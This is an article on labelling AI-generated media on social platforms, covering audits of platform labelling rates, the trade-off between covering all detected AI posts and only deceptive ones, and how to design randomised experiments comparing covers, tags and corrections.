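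Platforms label AI-generated files more reliably when the files' hidden signals are intact. In the upload test, Rijsbosch and colleagues used 17 files from ten AI tools, 15 of which carried such signals. The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads within a day: 14 of 17 on Instagram, 10 of 17 on TikTok, 7 of 17 on X and 5 of 8 on YouTube, which received only videos. Every platform labelled all the uploads it received from Google's Gemini. Together, the platforms labelled one of seven uploads from Kling, a video and image generator, although its files also carried metadata identifying them as AI-made.

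These results are better than earlier ones. The publication Indicator posted 516 AI-made images and videos on five platforms in 2025, and the platforms labelled 169 of them. In Indicator's second audit, in early 2026, LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of what it posted there, but Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Instagram's apparent improvement to 14 of 17 by September is encouraging, but the later audit was very small and used different files and AI tools.

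A test with fresh files also measures how platforms perform under the best conditions. Someone who wants to deceive people can remove the signals or choose a tool that never adds them, and is unlikely to volunteer a label. This may be why labels were much more common on posts that Rijsbosch and colleagues found through words such as "madewithai" than on posts about war or politicians.

### Counting the covers on 1,000 AI posts

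Suppose people post 1,000 AI-made items, of which 20 are deceptive. The platform detects half of the deceptive items and half of the rest, so it finds 500, including 10 deceptive ones. It never mistakes a genuine photograph for AI. It tags all 500 and must decide which to cover. Assume for now that reviewers can tell perfectly which of the 500 are deceptive.

| What the platform covers | Covers | Harmless posts covered | Deceptive posts with no cover |
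|---|---|---|---|
| Every detected AI post | 500 | 490 | 10 |
| Only detected deceptive posts | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Covering all 500 posts takes 50 times as many covers as covering only the deceptive ones, and catches no more of them. A viewer who opened every cover would find a deceptive post behind one in 50.

Reviewers make mistakes, which gives the broader policy of covering every detected post a small advantage. If reviewers recognise eight of the ten deceptive posts and wrongly flag 1% of the 490 harmless ones, the platform shows about 13 covers, five of them on harmless posts, and leaves 12 deceptive posts uncovered. The broader policy would reach two more deceptive posts but would require 487 more covers.

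Whether covering those two extra posts is worthwhile depends on how quickly people start to ignore covers. If each deceptive post has the same audience, the broad policy puts a cover on ten of them and the selective policy on eight. The broad policy prevents more viewings only if people turn back at its covers more than 80% as often as they do at the rarer ones. For example, if 40% of people turn back at a rare cover, more than 32% would have to turn back at a common one, even after learning that such covers are nearly always on harmless posts. That seems unlikely to me, given how people respond to repeated security warnings.

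The detection assumption is probably too generous as well. If the platform detects only a third of the deceptive posts, as the audit's labelling rate might suggest, it will find about seven and miss 13 under either policy. Those 13 will have no cover or tag, and the labels on other posts may make them look slightly more authentic.

More covers can't fix that. The platform has to find the posts another way, such as through user reports, and few platforms make reporting easy. TikTok was the only platform in Gao and colleagues' survey that mentioned users reporting undisclosed AI content, and it put those reports in the same category as general misinformation and harmful deepfakes. A resident who knows that Holt made no announcement may recognize the park video as fake sooner than any detector, but needs a way to report it.

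## Testing a label before relying on it

None of the experiments so far tested the same notice on the same AI-made video as a cover, a tag and a correction. The 2021 Twitter study didn't compare its cover with its tag, and the experiments with fabricated confessions and accusations put every warning first. A platform or regulator could run the full comparison with a few thousand people and a working imitation of a social media feed.

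### Six groups and one notice

The researcher assigns each participant at random to one of six groups.

| Group | Before the fake | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never exposed | Nothing | An unrelated video instead of the fake | Nothing |
| No label | Nothing | The fake | Nothing |
| Cover | The notice, with a choice to view or skip | The fake, for those who click | Nothing |
| Tag | Nothing | The fake, with the notice below it | Nothing |
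| Correction | Nothing | The fake | The notice |
| Cover and correction | The notice, with a choice to view or skip | The fake, for those who click | The notice, for those who clicked |

The notice might read "AI made this video. The announcement in it never happened." Every labelled group should get exactly those words, so that differences in wording can't affect the comparison as they may have in 2021. The law requires only the first sentence, so the platform should also test that sentence alone. If shown afterwards, that sentence would be a late AI label rather than a correction. Testing both versions takes ten groups instead of twelve, because both can be compared with the same two groups that see no notice.

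A cover would still differ from a tag both in showing the notice first and in making viewers click through a screen. To separate these effects, the platform can add a group that sees the notice for five seconds before the video starts, with nothing to click.

### What each comparison group is for

Suppose people who never saw a fake of Ines Holt rate her at 55 out of 100 on average, people who saw it without a label rate her at 40, and people who saw it with a tag rate her at 45. The fake lowered her rating by 15 points without a label and by 10 with the tag, so two-thirds of the damage remains.

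Without the never-exposed group, the researcher would know that the tag raised her rating by five points, but not that the rating was still ten points lower than among people who never saw the fake. If those people would also have rated her at 45, the tag had repaired the damage completely. Without the unlabelled group, the researcher would see the ten-point gap but couldn't tell whether the tag had done anything, because people who saw the fake without a tag might also have rated her at 45.

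Clark and Lewandowsky criticised earlier experiments on deepfake warnings for leaving out a comparison group that never saw the deepfake, but only one of their own three experiments had both comparison groups.

The never-exposed group should watch something unrelated. Clark and Lewandowsky instead showed that group the confession with its incriminating words drowned out. When asked whether the video showed what had actually happened, many people answered about the noise, including one who wrote, "Most of it was bleeped out". The researchers discarded that question's results, a loss that a small pilot might have prevented.

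### What to put in the feed

The feed needs several deceptive AI videos, some harmless AI items, and some authentic photographs and videos, including a few with false captions. The harmless AI items carry only the first sentence of the notice, in the same format as on the deceptive videos. The researcher can then count how many people skip a harmless video because of a cover, and see whether labels make people doubt true claims.

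ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts* describes an experiment by Lin and Zhang with eight posts about food safety and disease, written by GPT-4 in the style of the Chinese network Weibo. Half were accurate. The AI label lowered trust in the accurate posts and raised it in the false ones. A test with only false posts would have missed the loss of trust in accurate ones.

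The test feed should also include lightly edited photographs. Meta discovered only after launch that its "Made with AI" label was appearing on them, according to Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*.

Researchers should randomise people rather than posts. If one feed mixes labelled and unlabelled fakes, the labels can make the unlabelled fakes more believable, which is known as the implied authenticity effect. The comparison would then exaggerate how much a label reduces belief, by about a fifth if the effect is as large as Pawelczyk and colleagues measured.

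Ching and colleagues recommend first testing deepfakes on a separate group to check that they are convincing. If nobody believes a fake, a label can hardly reduce belief in it. They also recommend sharing the deepfakes with other researchers. In the studies they reviewed, many researchers kept their deepfakes private, and some of the videos that were available looked poor.

### Letting people skip

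People in the two cover groups must be free to choose not to watch, since a cover is largely meant to give them that choice. The researcher then has to compare everyone in those groups, including those who never watched, with everyone in the other groups.

Comparing only the people who watched the fake can reverse the result. Suppose a tag and a cover are each tested on 1,000 people, half of whom distrust the platform and half of whom trust it. Of those who watch, 40% of the distrustful and 20% of the trusting believe the fake. Everyone watches the tagged version, and 300 people believe it. Only 400 of the distrustful and 200 of the trusting click through the cover, and 200 people believe the fake (160 distrustful and 40 trusting). The cover results in fewer believers overall, but 33% of the people who watched believe the fake, compared with 30% for the tag.

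The cover left 100 fewer people deceived than the tag did. Looking only at the people who watched makes the cover seem slightly harmful, because 33% of them believed the fake with the cover and 30% with the tag.

Coppock (2019) describes the same mistake in a study of American election officials, who answered 70.5% of emails from senders with white-sounding names and 64.8% of those from senders with Latino-sounding names. The study then compared how friendly the replies were. But the sender's name had already affected which officials replied, so the comparison was between different kinds of officials.

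### Asking four questions, twice

Everyone answers questions about all four outcomes: how they feel about the person shown, whether the event happened, whether they would share the item, and whether AI made it. The feed's buttons can also record sharing. The question about AI should come last because it reveals what is being tested. Spearing and colleagues acknowledge that asking people directly whether a video was fake may have prompted the answer.

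It is useful to know what people already think of the official, but asking before the experiment can change how they react to it, while asking afterwards records an opinion that the experiment may already have changed. Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025) analyse this trade-off in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs*. A separate survey some days before the experiment, with the official's name among several others, should reduce both problems.

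The same people answer again a week later. None of the 22 deepfake studies that Ching and colleagues reviewed had a delayed follow-up, although the headline experiments suggest the best timing for a notice may be different when people are tested a week later. Ching and colleagues also raise the possibility of a "sleeper effect", in which a message gains influence as people forget their reason for discounting it. If that happens, the gap between the labelled and never-exposed groups will widen during the week.

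The delay creates an ethical problem. Researchers normally tell participants the truth about a fake as soon as possible, but doing so on the first day would give all six groups a correction. The researcher can limit the harm by choosing a low-stakes claim, getting a real official's consent to appear in the fake, and sending everyone, including people who have dropped out, the truth on the seventh day. Using a real official would also answer the objection that people treat invented characters as part of a story.

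### How many people it takes

For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is:

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

Here d is the smallest difference worth detecting, in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 comes from 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of size d.

| Smallest difference to detect | People per group | Total for six groups |
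|---|---|---|
| 0.54 | 53 | about 320 |
| 0.20 | about 390 | about 2,350 |
| 0.15 | about 700 | about 4,200 |
| 0.10 | about 1,570 | about 9,400 |

The first row gives the size of the groups in the 2021 Twitter study. Wittenberg and colleagues' labels lowered belief by 0.14 to 0.34 standard deviations compared with no label, and the difference between a cover and a tag is probably smaller than that. A sensible minimum is therefore about 700 people per group who finish the second survey.

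Adjusting for people's earlier opinions can reduce the number of participants a test needs. If their first rating of the official has a correlation of 0.7 with their later one, the number needed for that outcome falls to 1 − 0.7², or about half, of what it would be without the adjustment.

Testing whether a label works better in one situation than in another requires more participants. Spearing and colleagues calculated that 250 people in each of four groups would be enough to detect a "small" interaction, but on their measure that means the warning's effect differs by 0.4 standard deviations between two kinds of witness. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 785 people in each group.

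The researcher should also name the main comparison in advance. A study that measures four outcomes at two times needs eight tests to compare a cover with a tag. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about one in three.

The choice of participants in a test also matters. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) suggests that findings on AI labels may conflict partly because researchers rely on volunteers from online panels. It uses a random sample of British adults instead. To test a label, a platform can draw a random sample of its own users.

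### Errors of measurement

Participants may guess the purpose of the test and answer to please the researcher, or ignore a warning because they suspect a trick. An open question at the end ("What do you think this study was about?") will show how many guessed. A label that changes answers to unrelated questions is another sign that participants guessed. Spearing and colleagues tried to hide their purpose by first asking five questions about other matters, such as how well the police had handled the crash.

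It is also hard to generalise from a test with one video, however many people watch it. Suppose a label's effect varies from video to video with a standard deviation of 0.2. The result from a single video could miss the average effect by 0.4 in either direction, and recruiting more people wouldn't reduce that margin. Using 16 videos would reduce it to about 0.1. Even a second video can reveal that the effect varies, so researchers should report the results for each video.

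Some reports treat recognizing a fake as the same thing as disbelieving it. In Spearing and colleagues' first experiment, the warning accounted for 27% of the variation in whether people thought the video was fake, but only 13% of the variation in how guilty they thought the politician was. Reporting only the first figure would have made the warning look much more useful than it was. Gallegos and colleagues avoided this problem in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) by measuring people's support for a policy before and after they read a message about it.

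### People who leave between surveys

Dropout distorts a test's results most when it differs between groups. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), 32 people dropped out of the group that had a debunking conversation with a chatbot, three dropped out of the group that chatted about something irrelevant, and nobody dropped out of the group that read a list of facts. The researchers included the dropouts in the analysis and assumed that their beliefs had not changed.

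*A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) had a similar problem. During the opening briefing alone, its two most demanding conditions lost 25 and 17 people, compared with 10 or 11 in each of the others. The paper includes the caveat that people who stayed in those two conditions may have been more patient or motivated.

Both studies also calculated Lee bounds, which show how far uneven dropout could have changed a result. Suppose that 630 of 700 people in the tag group return after a week, but only 560 of 700 in the cover group. The researcher compares the groups twice, once without the 70 strongest believers in the tag group and once without its 70 weakest. If the cover does better both times, uneven dropout alone is unlikely to explain its advantage. The method assumes that the cover may cause some people to drop out but doesn't keep anyone in the study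 who would otherwise have left.

The researcher also has to recruit enough people to allow for those who drop out. For *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), 17,095 people installed a browser extension that altered their social media feeds, but only 9,386 kept it for at least a week. At that rate, a researcher who needs 4,200 people at the end would have to start with about 7,650.

### Analysing only people who believed the label

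People who accepted the label are no longer a random group, so looking only at them may not show whether a fake influences people who know it is fake.

Suppose half of the voters like Holt and rate her at 60, and half dislike her and rate her at 40, so the average among voters who never saw the video is 50. A tag labels the video as fake, and 90% of those who like her accept the tag, compared with 50% of those who dislike her. This pattern is plausible, since Sharevski and colleagues found that people tended to see fakes as authentic when they disliked the subject. Even if the video did no harm, the people who accepted the tag would rate her at about 53. If the video lowered each of their ratings by three points, their average would be about 50, and comparing them with voters who never saw it would show no damage.

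Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres explain in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (2018) that selecting participants based on something the experiment may have affected can bias the result in any direction and by any amount. They found this or a related practice in 35 of 75 experimental articles from three leading political science journals.

Attention checks after the video can cause the same problem. Clark and Lewandowsky removed 29 people from their first experiment and 49 from their second based on their answers to a question about the hidden money, while Spearing and colleagues kept everyone.

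The main result should therefore compare whole groups. A second estimate can cover only people who took in the notice. *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (Nakamura and Imai, 2026) describes a method for this that uses three separate questions. Attentive people sometimes slip and inattentive people sometimes guess correctly, but if those errors are unrelated, researchers can use the pattern of agreement among the three answers to estimate roughly how many people were paying attention.

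Nakamura and Imai reanalysed an experiment in which Americans read ten tips for spotting false news. Only 65.6% answered all three questions about the tips correctly at the first attempt, but Nakamura and Imai estimate that 83.6% had taken in the tips. Using the lower figure would have exaggerated the benefit to readers who took them in. For a label, the three questions could cover whether there was a notice, what it said and which item it was on.

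### Field experiments with AI labels

An imitation feed gives the researcher control, but people know that they are in a study. In *Outer Limits*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) came closer to ordinary use with a browser tool that puts test posts into Reddit's real interface on the participant's own screen, so other users never see them. In a check with 219 people, they found no significant sign that the test posts seemed different from real ones. However, they counted the two as equivalent if they differed by less than half a standard deviation, a margin that would be far too wide for comparing a cover with a tag.

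Only platforms can easily randomise labels during ordinary use, and most published examples concern commerce. In *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, Choi, Ghose and colleagues report an experiment with 152,634 users of an Asian car-sales platform, run between November 2024 and August 2025. Some users saw a summary of a car's strengths and weaknesses, drawn from customer reviews, with or without the label "AI-Generated".

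The rate of requests for a dealer appointment was 3.0% with the label and 2.5% without it, but the purchase rate was 0.05% with the label and 0.10% without. Anyone who measured only appointments would have concluded that the label was good for sales. Detecting a fall from 0.10% to 0.05% takes about 47,000 observations per group, so testing for rare outcomes needs a platform's resources. The experiment doesn't show anything about fakes, because there was no false claim for the label to counter.

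Advertising research has the same limitation. The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* reports a large effect, but clicks could fall because people distrust the advertisement or because they dislike AI. ContentGrip's *AI disclosure labels show no downside in ad metrics, MediaScience study finds* describes a rare comparison of label timings in video. In the study, 900 Americans saw advertisements with no label, a label in the first three seconds, a label in seconds four to six, a label throughout, or an icon. None of the labels appeared to hurt the advertisements' performance. But if the five groups were equal, each had 180 people, so the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.3 standard deviations or more. An AI video company also took part in the research.

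Observing labelled and unlabelled posts is no substitute for testing a label. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) found no significant difference in engagement between the two on TikTok, but for nearly all the posts, the creator had chosen whether to add a label. Creators who add labels may make different videos from those who don't.

For deceptive fakes, a platform could test labels in the imitation feed first, then compare the best cover and the best tag on real users. It should not leave a known deceptive fake unlabelled for an experiment, so the unlabelled group has to stay in the imitation feed. The never-exposed group is easier to create on a live platform, which can withhold the fake from a random 1% of the accounts that would otherwise have seen it and ask them the same questions as everyone else a week later.
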